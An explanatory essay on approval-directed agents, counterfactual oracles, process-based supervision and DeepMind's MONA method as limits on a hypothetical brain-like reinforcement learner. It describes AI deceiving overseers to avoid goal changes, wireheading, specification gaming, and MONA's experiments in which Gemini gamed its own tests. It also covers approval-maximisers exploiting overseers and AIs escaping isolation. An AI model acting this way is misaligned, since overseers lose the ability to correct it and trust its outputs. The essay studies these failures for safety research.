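# Approval-directed agents and counterfactual oracles as limits on a brain-like reinforcement learner

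## A learner that plans, and two designs meant to limit it

Approval-directed agents and counterfactual oracles are two proposed designs for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both come from AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems with the motivations their designers intended. An approval-directed agent chooses its actions by how highly a person would rate them. A counterfactual oracle answers questions and earns reward for accurate answers only when nobody reads them. Both designs aim to get useful work from a very capable system while removing its possible reasons to manipulate people or pursue long-term goals of its own.

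How well the designs do this depends on the kind of system they are applied to. A program that can only sort a fixed list of options by their scores gives little trouble, but one that learns from experience, predicts the results of its own behaviour and plans accordingly may find routes to a high score that the designer never considered. Brain-like AGI would be the second kind of program. It is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns the way the human brain learns in a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He set out the theory in a series of posts in 2022 and revised them in January 2026.

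### The parts of the learner

Byrnes begins by dividing the brain according to whether a region has to learn its job. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* he assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, to a "learning subsystem" whose output is useless at first and improves with experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the remainder, a "steering subsystem" that the genome wires in advance. Among other things, the steering subsystem sends out the signals from which the learning subsystem learns. On this view a squirrel and a human have broadly similar learning machinery, and they turn out so differently in large part because one brainstem rewards burying nuts and the other rewards, say, social status. (Byrnes admits that this is a simplification.)

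Four parts of the machine version matter here. The *world model* predicts what will happen, including what will happen if the agent carries out a given plan. It starts out empty and learns by predicting the next sensory input and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. The *thought generator* draws on the world model to produce thoughts, which for Byrnes include memories, perceptions and plans. The *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward a thought will lead to. The *reward function* is ordinary source code, written by a programmer, that provides the ground-truth signal of how well things are going, as pain and the taste of food do for an animal.

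Engineers call this arrangement model-based reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from reward and consults a model of the world before it acts. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a version of it that nobody has yet invented for machines. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces the revised series, he writes of a "reward function slot" into which future programmers can put whatever they want. He says no one knows what code they should put there to get an AGI that cares whether people live or die.

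Part of the difficulty is that the reward function has to be crude, because the programmer writes it before the world model has learned anything. The code cannot point to where the world model will store its concept of debt or honesty. The brainstem has the same problem. Byrnes proposes that evolution got around it with many learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one reads the current thought and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as salivating or crying, so a purely abstract idea can set off an innate response. The value function is the most important of these predictors because its output determines which thoughts persist.

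### One decision, from thought to correction

In Byrnes's example, a person who is downstairs feels cold. The thought generator produces "I'll go and put on my sweater". The value function assigns this thought a positive number, since similar thoughts have led to warmth in the past. The positive value keeps the thought active, so it strengthens, leads to follow-up thoughts and starts to direct the muscles, and the person sets off up the stairs. If the value had been negative, the thought would have vanished and the generator would have produced another. People often compare options one after another in this way, thinking of the gym, then of the café, and keeping whichever seems better. Recordings from the hippocampus suggest that rats at a fork in a maze also imagine one route and then the other.

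The climb takes about thirty seconds, during which no reward arrives. The person continues because the value function keeps returning a positive estimate and the steering subsystem, which has no evidence of its own yet, does not override it. Once the sweater is on, warmth and touch provide that evidence, and the steering subsystem replaces the estimate with its own signal. Any difference between that signal and the estimate corrects the value function.

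The method of correction is *temporal-difference learning*. In its textbook form, if thought A leads to thought B and a reward r arrives on the way, then the value V of A moves part of the way toward the reward plus the value of B:

V(A) ← V(A) + α × (r + γ × V(B) − V(A))

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction, while γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose a warm sweater is worth 10, α is one half, γ is 1, and all values start at zero. After one trip, the thought of climbing the stairs for the sweater has a value of 5. On the next trip, the idea of fetching the sweater rises to 2.5, because it led to a thought now worth 5, and climbing rises to 7.5. Given enough trips, both approach 10, and the idea of fetching the sweater becomes attractive before anything pleasant has happened. In Byrnes's version, the steering subsystem either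 passes the estimate along or overrides it, but value moves back to earlier thoughts in the same way.

Backing up value one step at a time would be far too slow for long plans. If a step lasts 0.3 seconds, a holiday planned a month ahead is roughly ten million steps away, so learning to plan one this way would take about ten million holidays. Byrnes proposes that the value function instead takes concepts as input. A concept such as "getting my sweater" is active at the bottom of the stairs as well as at the top. When reward arrives, the concepts active at that moment gain value, which then counts towards every later plan that includes them. This process is called *credit assignment*. A single experience may be enough, so a reward that lasts a few seconds can lead to plans that run for weeks. Byrnes gives the example of eating one slice of a Swedish cake, liking it, and two years later (hypothetically,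 he says) dropping hints in blog posts ahead of his birthday.

### How much of this is established

All of this is a hypothesis about brains, and even more so about future AI. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The essay also cites some support, including a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put most of its species-specific instructions there, but the finding could fit other theories too. Most evolutionary psychologists reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could take more or less time.

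Today's large language models differ from a brain-like learner. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation, that is, from training to continue text that people wrote. He thinks this is also why they mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, and he warns against expecting the same of brain-like AGI. The word "overwhelmingly" is open to dispute, since developers now also use a good deal of reinforcement learning. Still, a chatbot's good behavior is weak evidence about a learner that gets its motives from a reward function and keeps learning throughout its life. Inferences from such a learner to chatbots are just as weak. The Asterisk essay concedes that if language models reach general intelligence without an explicit world model or continual learning, Byrnes's model will be of little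 use for AI safety.

### What the reward pays for and what the learner wants

The agent described above picks the thoughts that its value function rates highly, rather than trying to maximise its future reward, as people often assume a reinforcement learner does. Such an agent wants something if its value function gives high values to plans containing that thing. Byrnes uses himself as an example. He has never taken cocaine, and although he is quite sure it would give him intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent. His world model includes the drug's effect, but his value function has never received the correction that a dose would supply.

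This leaves two places where an agent's motives can diverge from the designer's intention. The first is between the intention and the reward function. The designer has to express the intention in code, the code captures something slightly different, and the agent earns reward in a way that nobody intended. AI researchers call this *specification gaming*, or outer misalignment. One program that learned to play Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game forever. Another, in a boat-racing game, ran up points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the course. Having a human judge the agent does not necessarily help. Byrnes notes that if the reward comes from a button that a person presses when satisfied, the result could be an AGI that tortures people until they press it.

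The other place is between the reward function and the value function. Any history of rewards is consistent with many motives, which can favour different actions in situations that have not come up yet. If an AI receives a penalty each time someone catches it lying, both "lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad" fit the record. The difference shows only when the AI thinks of a lie that nobody would detect. *Goal misgeneralisation*, or inner misalignment, is learning values that fit past rewards but diverge from them in new situations. The problem gets worse with intelligence, because an intelligent agent keeps coming up with plans unlike anything it has tried, and the value function can only evaluate them by extrapolating from fragments of old plans.

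The value function should not simply match the reward function as closely as possible. A perfectly accurate value function would give an enormous score to wireheading, the plan of breaking into the reward code and setting the signal to its maximum. But an inaccurate value function is, by definition, a case of inner misalignment. Byrnes therefore proposes judging each correction by whether it brings the agent's plans closer to what the designer intended, rather than by whether it makes the value function more accurate.

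### Why control is useful for almost any aim

A misplaced motive is likely to be harmful, because a planner with almost any aim about the future has reason to do some of the same things along the way. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that wants to cure cancer. It will do better at this if nobody shuts it down or reprograms it, if it has more knowledge, money and influence, and if more copies of it are at work. Alignment researchers call this pattern *instrumental convergence*. The AGI doesn't need to want power for its own sake. When the programmer opens her laptop to change its goals, it gives a low value to the thought "I will let her, and then cancer is less likely to be cured" and discards it, then settles on "I will trick her into leaving me alone", which it values highly.

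The argument applies only to preferences about how the world will be, especially weeks, months or more from now, because money and influence take time to become useful. An agent that cares only about some feature of its present action has much less use for them. Byrnes does not think that powerful AI must have exclusively long-range preferences, since people have a mixture and together they developed language, science and the world economy.

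Instrumental convergence also undermines the usual way of fixing an agent. Programmers today train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward function if they dislike the result, as they would with the burning boat. An agent that is good enough at planning will treat such a change as an obstacle to its goals, and may behave well until the programmers can no longer intervene.

### Two ways to take the reasons away

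The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which is meant to have no goals of its own. It takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest, where the overseer is the person or system whose rating counts as approval. Deception is useful to the cancer-curing AGI because of what it would later make possible. For an approval-directed agent, deceiving the overseer is just an action that the overseer would rate badly. The overseer may approve of an action because of its distant consequences, but the agent need not care about them.

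The philosopher and AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed the counterfactual oracle for a narrower task, answering questions. People act on answers, so a forecast of a bank run can start one, and a system that earns reward for accurate forecasts has an incentive to make self-fulfilling ones. In Armstrong's design, a random *erasure event* occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process scores it later. The oracle can earn reward only in those episodes. Since no one sees the answer, it can't influence anyone, and the oracle can increase its reward only by being accurate.

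Both designs describe what an agent should be like, but a brain-like learner gets its character through training, so the first question is whether anybody can write the design as a reward signal. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes lists drives that a programmer might try to install in an AGI. One is a drive to do whatever its human supervisor wants, which he notes no one knows how to implement. Researchers therefore tend to settle for something that code can score. He cites AI safety via debate, in which two copies of a system argue about a question. A program can award a point for winning the debate, but nobody knows how to write a reward for giving the right answer when the right answer is unknown. The oracle therefore has an advantage, at least for questions whose answers a machine can eventually check, because approval needs a person, or a stand-in for one, to supply the ratings.

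The other question is whether a learner trained on such a signal ends up with the intended limits. Even a faultless reward function only partly determines this, because the agent chooses between plans using its value function, which is shaped by whichever concepts were active when reward arrived. After a thousand high ratings, an agent might value doing the work well, but it might equally value the overseer's good opinion or the appearance of a high number in a log file. A capable planner could start arranging any of these months in advance.

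## How an approval-directed agent chooses its actions

Christiano set out the proposal in his December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an AI called Arthur is guided by the ratings that its human overseer, Hugh, would give if he considered each available action at length.

### The decision rule

Write R(a) for the rating, between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give action a after long consideration. Arthur usually can't be sure what R(a) is, so it uses the expected value E[R(a)], which averages the ratings Hugh might give, weighted by how likely Arthur thinks each one is. The rule is then:

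choose the action a with the largest E[R(a)]

A goal-directed agent instead has a utility function U that scores outcomes. If P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, its rule is:

choose the action a with the largest sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o)

A goal-directed agent weighs consequences itself, whereas Arthur takes them into account only as far as Hugh would. Suppose Arthur runs a research project and finds a fault that would make Hugh cancel the project. The project has a 60% chance of success if Arthur hides the fault and a 10% chance if Arthur reports it. An agent that wants only the project's success would hide the fault. Arthur considers how Hugh would rate each action if Hugh understood the situation. If Hugh would rate hiding the fault 0.05 and reporting it 0.9, Arthur reports it.

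The same reasoning applies to switching the agent off. In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an agent that has firm instructions to shut down but believes it could serve its users better by staying on. The agent shuts down if its users would rate that more highly. Alignment researchers call this readiness to accept correction *corrigibility*, and Christiano thinks it follows almost immediately from the rule. He concedes that the rule explains little about how a reasoner should doubt its own reasoning, because it leaves that problem to the overseer.

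Leaving decisions to the overseer also avoids fixing them in advance. A goal-directed agent that is given the wrong goal, or a faulty way of handling tiny probabilities, may never correct the mistake. Arthur will look for flaws in its own design, or replace its decision procedure, if Hugh would approve of its doing so. It therefore remains approval-directed only as long as Hugh would want it to.

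### The weaker of the two

Christiano says the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the less capable of Arthur and Hugh, since Arthur does something only if it looks good to both. In a game of chess, Arthur plays the move it expects Hugh to rate highest, even if it can see a better one.

Hugh's abilities limit Arthur less than they might seem to, because Arthur acts on the ratings Hugh would give after careful thought. This hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a second, with powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight to help him. The real Hugh need not be present. Hugh can also rate smaller decisions. In chess, if he rates each choice of which line of play to explore next instead of the final move, the resulting program may play far better than he does. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano imagines one person overseeing a warehouse of thousands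 of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day, or even a month. A sophisticated machine told "Please be careful with those boxes" can infer that its overseer would object to dropping them, while a weak one has to ask regularly.

Christiano also argues that rating actions is much easier than rating outcomes. To rate an outcome, Hugh might have to evaluate billions of years of history in a world as strange to him as ours would be to the first farmers, whereas he can rate an action knowing only what the AI knows. *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think, and doesn't need to find out where it actually is.

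That demand is smaller, but it is still large when the AI knows much more than any person. A key question for Christiano is whether people with AI assistants can understand everything their AI systems understand.

### Three implementations

The 2014 essay shows how the rule could become code by assuming that a black box handles the difficult reasoning and describing what a programmer would add. In the easiest case, the black box answers questions in ordinary language by assigning probabilities to sentences. The programmer asks it how Hugh would rate action a on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The program gets a prediction for every available action and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The programmer can specify a wiser overseer by rewording the question.

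At the other extreme, the module can assign probabilities only to perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x", so the programmer has to define Hugh's considered approval as an algorithm. Christiano had written such definitions elsewhere but was "pretty hesitant" about them. He expected real systems to fall between these two cases, sharing some but not all human concepts with their programmers.

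The hardest case Christiano considers is a learner that sees only examples. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of its sequence of observations and of the ratings that apply at each time step. At step T it chooses the action with the highest expected rating for that step, then records what it observes next. At any time Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any step, including actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur updates its model. The program contains no definition of "Hugh's approval", so Arthur has to infer from the examples that the ratings are whatever Hugh will enter.

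Christiano says that Arthur, unlike a standard reward maximiser, would make no effort to manipulate these judgements. Readers disputed this as soon as he posted the essay, because Arthur's actions can change what Hugh later enters. Christiano would not have used the method where the stakes were high. But in a later note he wrote that it was the closest of the three methods to end-to-end training of a neural network, which he had come to think was the case to aim for. It is also the closest to a brain-like learner, because that learner's world model starts out empty and so has no concept of approval for the programmer to point to.

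### Why ratings need a graded scale

In a simple setting, Hugh can rate the best action 1 and all the others 0. Christiano shows how this goes wrong with an example in which Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will.

Suppose Arthur can either cross the bridge or take a detour. Crossing is the best action if the bridge holds, which Arthur thinks is 99% likely, so under the simple scheme the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour. Arthur drives across, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to save a little time, because Hugh's ratings record which action is best but not how much worse the other one is.

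Christiano offers two fixes. First, Hugh could judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Second, Hugh's ratings could reflect how good or bad each result would be. If Hugh gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for driving onto one that collapses, and 0.995 for the detour, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has a higher one.

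Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both repairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a collapse scores 0, the second repair works only if the penalty for taking the detour is smaller than the probability of a collapse. To deter Arthur from a one-in-ten-thousand risk, Hugh would have to take less than 0.0001 off the detour's score, a smaller difference than people can reliably judge. The first repair doesn't need such precision, but Hugh has to know what Arthur believes and which possibilities it is considering.

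### What counts as considering at length

The rule refers to what Hugh would say after reflection, and *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that a formal definition of approval therefore needs formal definitions of "Hugh" and "reflection". In an online discussion that compared approval-direction with rival proposals, one critic argued that an approval-directed agent has to learn or specify what "considering at length" means, and that it needs a model of the present human as a starting point for the reflection. The critic doubted that approval-direction was much more robust than the rival proposals, because they face the same difficulties.

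One reply was that an error here would make Arthur less useful but not dangerous. Another was that Arthur only has to imitate the ratings the reflection produces, and it can learn to do that from ordinary training on examples. It doesn't need to locate a person in its world model and work out what that person would conclude.

Training can do this only if the examples exist. A developer can pay Hugh to think about an action for an afternoon and record his answer, but nobody has recordings of what he would say after a year. Christiano accepts this limit and expects that, when people actually have to do the reflection, it will consist of fairly short interactions, perhaps a week long, between people and existing AI systems. He calls it a big open question whether that would leave them well enough informed. So learning from examples largely answers the critic, but only by replacing long reflection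 with the shorter reflection that people can actually do.

### When the ratings are wrong

Christiano claims that approval-direction fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent does its work half-heartedly. He will soon notice unless he has approved of actions that hide the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has reason to conceal the error and resist its users.

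In his essay on act-based agents (a wider family that includes approval-directed ones), Christiano compares the correct understanding of human preferences to a point inside a massive crater. Even a vague understanding is enough to predict that people don't approve of being killed. An agent anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do without manipulating the answer, which eventually leads it to the right behaviour.

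Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A system that predicts human approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, under a slightly wrong definition of utility. It might then kill its users because that definition recommends it. Christiano replies that this would be a terrible prediction, one that a human would find comically bad. He leaves open how much of that obviousness comes from our being humans predicting other humans.

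Ryan Carey's comment on the same essay seems to me more damaging. He argues that the crater protects an agent that picks actions roughly as people do, but perhaps not one that searches for the highest-rated action. Suppose Hugh would rate the best honest plan 0.9, but misreads one plan in 100,000 so badly that he would rate it 1. An agent that samples a sensible plan will almost never pick one of these, but an agent that scores a million plans and takes the top one will find about ten of them and choose one.

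Christiano concedes in *In defense of maximization* that the highest-rated action may be one that the overseer misunderstands, or a persuasive argument that exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely looking at the proposal could compromise the overseer's computer. He writes that an approval-maximiser seeks out such cases.

He gives four reasons for being less worried than this suggests. First, Hugh rates actions, not outcomes, so the possible failures are limited to misunderstandings and attacks on Hugh. Second, Hugh can have other AI systems of similar ability look for objections to a proposal or argue for alternatives. Third, he can use slightly weaker systems beforehand to find flaws in the rating process. Finally, the agent's internal decisions could also be approval-directed, so that it never looks for ways to fool Hugh.

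These are reasonable answers, but three of them depend on mechanisms that the decision rule doesn't include. If an unaided human rated proposals from a powerful search, I would not expect the agent to be merely listless. In Christiano's example, apathetic Hugh produces a listless agent because his ratings are careless across the board, whereas the dangerous errors are rare ones that a search can find.

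### Scaling up the overseer

The helpers come from a process that Christiano calls bootstrapping. A person who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than he is. With that agent's help, he can oversee one that is slightly smarter again, and so on. Formally, an action's rating is the one Hugh would give if asked, and he may consult Arthur before answering. The Arthur he consults is also approval-directed, so its actions are rated by a Hugh who can consult Arthur in turn. The definition therefore covers the whole regress before Arthur takes its first action. In practice, Arthur starts out as a poor assistant and improves as it collects ratings, which improves the overseer as well.

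*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a procedure in which one learner proposes actions and the system carries out 99% of them without review. In the other 1% of cases, a second learner may challenge the proposal. If it does, the system holds the action back while a human operator, helped by other approval-directed agents, scores both the proposal and the challenge.

Christiano names three things that have to be true for this to work:

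- The systems must be able to explain their choices nearly as well as they make them.
- The operator, with help, must be able to judge those explanations as if she were as smart as the helpers.
- No learner can be allowed to discover proposals that are bad but immune to criticism.

He had recommended passing all output through a slightly less intelligent filter. He withdrew the idea because the stronger systems might implicitly communicate with the filter, and said this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

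In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky doubts that weak agents can be combined into strong ones. He sees a likely bottleneck in a system built from copies of a starting agent that each run for at most a day in total. Christiano argues in the same exchange that the method can be safe. He says unwanted aims come from specific optimisation pressures, so one can start with weak agents that lack such aims, combine them in ways that add ability without adding those pressures, and repeat. Even if he is right about safety, the combined system may not become very capable.

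In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the algorithms Christiano developed for bootstrapping, but tries to keep the idea of approval-direction without them. He wants the *current* overseer to evaluate the plan. If an agent considered brainwashing its overseer, Hugh, the brainwashed Hugh would be pleased with the plan, but today's Hugh would give it a low score.

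However, no person can inspect the billions or trillions of plans involved, especially when they are expressed in terms of an inscrutable world model. The agent needs a learned stand-in for Hugh, and Byrnes doesn't know how to obtain one or what happens when it differs from the real person. He also offers no solution to the problem that the stand-in can't evaluate advanced engineering ideas that Hugh wouldn't understand.

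AI companies have been more willing to rely on bootstrapping. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *why would ai companies use human level ai to do alignment* describes it as a central feature of the safety plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and asks whether the companies will spend the resources on it when the time comes. Their plans show that the idea is influential but are not evidence that it works.

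### Approval for internal decisions

Arthur's predictions depend on many smaller decisions, such as which calculation to run next. If Arthur chooses each calculation because it will help to predict Hugh, then Arthur still has an internal goal. Christiano proposes applying the same rule to these decisions, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. In a small example from his own programming, Christiano had written a function that used a crude heuristic to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict which he would choose.

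Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* describes two ways to judge an internal decision. A designer can judge it by its effect on the rating of the final action, or give each internal decision i its own approval function, Vᵢ. Christiano prefers separate functions because Hugh, the human overseer, would presumably not approve of a search for ways to trick him, even if that search raised the final rating. But if the rules for scoring internal steps are too crude, the system may end up judging those steps by the final rating anyway.

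An approval-directed agent can't choose every internal step by approval, because a computer has to move numbers between registers even to ask whether Hugh would approve of moving a number between registers. Christiano answers that goal-directed programs also rely on plain instructions and simple heuristics at the lowest level. A commenter objected that internal approval only moves the errors in Hugh's ratings down a level. Christiano replied that problems arise only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one.

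*Possibility of act-based agents*, a page of Issa Rice's personal notes, records the worry that the best way to predict a human may be to build something inside the agent that pursues goals, and that it might eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around it. In a brain-like learner, the learned value function makes the internal decisions by choosing which thoughts to keep. Those decisions would be approval-directed if the value function favoured a thought because Hugh would approve of thinking it.

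### Christiano's own list of pitfalls

The 2014 essay ends with three main concerns. The first two are whether approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether programmers could define them by examples. Christiano was cautiously optimistic about both. The third, which he thought was probably the most important, is whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour internally. He guessed that this depends on how AI develops.

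Christiano also lists smaller problems. Long reflection might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he is living in a simulation, so it may be better to ask what he would say after a few ordinary hours at his desk. Arthur might be unable to work out what Hugh approves of, but Christiano expects this to make it inert, and Hugh can always approve of "consult Hugh".

A designer might also specify the wrong overseer by accident. If that overseer were intelligent, it would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, to keep him from correcting the mistake. Christiano thinks a mistaken definition is unlikely to pick out another intelligent being, but he sees more danger when Arthur learns from examples. Somebody else might enter false ratings, which could change Arthur's behavior as soon as it expected them. Or the simplest explanation of Hugh's past ratings might be a program that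 mimics them in order to influence Arthur later.

Christiano also doubted at first that a designer could obtain such an agent by testing many candidates as black boxes and keeping those that behave well. An agent that maximised Hugh's reported approval in every test might not do so elsewhere, just as humans do not reliably maximise their own reproduction. He later withdrew this conclusion and made it a priority either to handle the case or to understand exactly what prevents this.

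*Concrete approval-directed agents* takes a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm as given. Developers can turn a person's ratings into a reward for each step, as the researcher David Lindner describes on the podcast AXRP (2025), but the decision rule doesn't specify this or any other training method. It defines which action Arthur should take once Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings and chooses by them, and a brain-like learner does neither at first.

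## Using approval as the reward signal

The simplest way to make a reinforcement learner approval-directed would be to use each of Hugh's ratings as its reward. Whether that works depends on how far back in time the learner assigns credit for each rating.

### Two ratings in a row

Suppose a learner takes two steps, and Hugh rates each from 0 to 1. In the first step it chooses action A or B, which affects how well it can do in the second.

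| First action | Rating of first step | Rating of second step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

A learner that maximizes the sum of its rewards picks B, while an approval-directed agent picks A, because Hugh rates A more highly and the next rating doesn't affect this choice. Most reinforcement learners fall in between, because they discount the later reward by γ. They compare 0.8 + 0.5γ for A with 0.6 + 0.9γ for B, which are equal when γ is 0.5. Since γ is usually set just below 1, the learner picks B.

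This may be harmless. B might be a dull morning of cleaning data, which allows a much better analysis in the afternoon. But B might also be a vague report that hides a mistake. Hugh doesn't much like the report, but it leaves him in a trusting mood for the next proposal. The learner gets the same ratings in both cases, so it learns to accept a lower rating now for a higher one later, whatever the reason.

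If only the current rating counts, Hugh has to consider an action's later effects when he rates it. He can give the data cleaning 0.9 right away if he sees what it is for, but he has no reason to do the same for the vague report.

Stopping credit at the end of each step means setting γ to zero there. The temporal-difference correction then becomes:

V(a) ← V(a) + α × (r − V(a))

Over many repetitions, V(a) settles near the average rating that action a receives. This average is the expected rating E[R(a)] that Arthur is supposed to use to choose actions, at least in situations the learner has met often enough.

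Hugh also has to rate each proposal before anyone carries it out. If he waits until the learner has acted, the action can influence its own rating within the same step, for instance by flattering him or altering a log he consults. A discount factor of zero does not prevent this.

### Process-based supervision

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described a training scheme that meets both conditions and called it process-based supervision. He says he got the idea mainly from Christiano, and he cites an earlier post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought. Byrnes misunderstood the scheme until he and Karnofsky had exchanged some 7,000 words of comments. He then wrote his own reconstruction in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, with a brain-like learner in mind. It works as follows:

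1. The AI thinks in isolation. It can't send data out or talk to people, although it may read a stored copy of the internet.
2. When it wants something done outside, it proposes a step. This can be a suggestion for people to act on, or a command that a simple script could execute, such as an email with its address.
3. For a small fraction of proposals, the operators freeze everything and carry out an audit. They judge how sensible the proposal looks without executing it, perhaps by comparing it with the results of running the same stretch of thinking again.
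4. They update the AI on that judgement alone, and only for what it did since the previous step ended.

All the other proposals go ahead, so the AI can act in the world, but the consequences of its actions never affect its training signal.

In Byrnes's example, an AI is working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. It might think for five hours in a way that no human can follow and then propose a single email. Byrnes first assumed that the method must limit this hidden thinking. He now thinks that may be true of Stuhlmüller and Byun's version but not of Karnofsky's.

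Process-based supervision is meant to prevent an AI from gradually learning to deceive. Suppose an AI gets a quicker answer from a supplier by exaggerating who it works for, and nobody notices. The project goes better, so ordinary training reinforces the exaggeration, and over time the AI becomes bolder and harder to catch. Under process-based supervision, auditors may still miss the false claim when they read the email, but the AI gets no reward for the quicker answer.

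Byrnes agrees that the scheme solves this problem. He thinks ordinary computer security would prevent the AI from escaping its isolation by accident, benefiting from the access and learning to do it again. He accepts that the AI will learn to make proposals look better than they are, though he finds this much less alarming than an AI that learns to escape. He does not think the scheme stops a capable AI from forming longer-term aims for other reasons, and he expects it to make the AI much less useful.

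This training is meant to produce an attitude with no close human equivalent. Byrnes imagines a worker who believes, each time she is about to send an email, that the world will end at that moment and her boss will be waiting at the gates of heaven to judge the email. She presses Send, the world carries on, and she believes the same thing about the next email. Even a lazy or dishonest employee cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss, but this worker doesn't, because she believes the world will end before her emails can have any effect.

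### The objective in MONA

In January 2025, Google DeepMind published a version of the idea that researchers could test. The method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set it out alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. At step i, ordinary training pushes the agent towards the action that maximises

r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + …

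up to the end of the episode. MONA pushes it towards the action that maximises

rᴵ(i) + rᴬ(i)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that an agent can gain foresight through the reward, when the person who sets it thinks ahead, or through the optimisation, when the algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier actions. Most of the power of reinforcement learning normally comes from the optimisation. Their method removes this second source and relies on the overseer's foresight, so the agent has an incentive to follow a long-term strategy only if it makes sense to a human.

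MONA targets what the DeepMind team calls multi-step reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. It does not prevent an undesired action that earns a high rating by itself. In some runs, for example, the team's coding agent wrote a program that looked up each test case and returned the expected answer. The team argues that people can spot and prevent such single steps more easily than long plans, because a single step offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and has less effect on the world.

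Farquhar and colleagues explain MONA with a diagram of the agent's situation in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the decision. Under ordinary training, an action affects later states and, through them, every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the paths end at the immediate state and the current ratings. The agent therefore has no incentive to act now to influence a later rating, but it still has an incentive to mislead whoever is rating it now.

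The MONA paper also proves that an agent with a short horizon can still perform well. Suppose the approval for each action is the value of taking that action and then continuing as a human expert would. The expert's own choice is always among the options, so an agent that picks the highest-rated option does at least as well as the expert from every state, whereas an exact imitator would only match the expert. If the approval instead assumes optimal play afterwards, MONA finds the optimal strategy. Both proofs assume that the ratings are accurate and that training finds the best action. An overseer who could rate actions accurately in a hard domain would already know a great deal about it.

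### Three experiments

In two of the experiments, the DeepMind team ran two-step tasks with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. The two methods differed only in whether the reward from the second step also counted toward the first.

In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness but ignored whether the tests covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The dataset had 649 training problems and 500 evaluation problems. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team told it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

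After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later the model learned to return a constant. With MONA, the model wrote varied tests and sorted the list. It earned less of the reward measured in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests, and this pattern held across ten random seeds. The MONA model had also tried easy tests during training, but the reward for passing them never reached the step in which it wrote them.

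The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model summarised each application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The team made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer (Welsh applicants were good risks and English ones were not), while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so using only cash flow it could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

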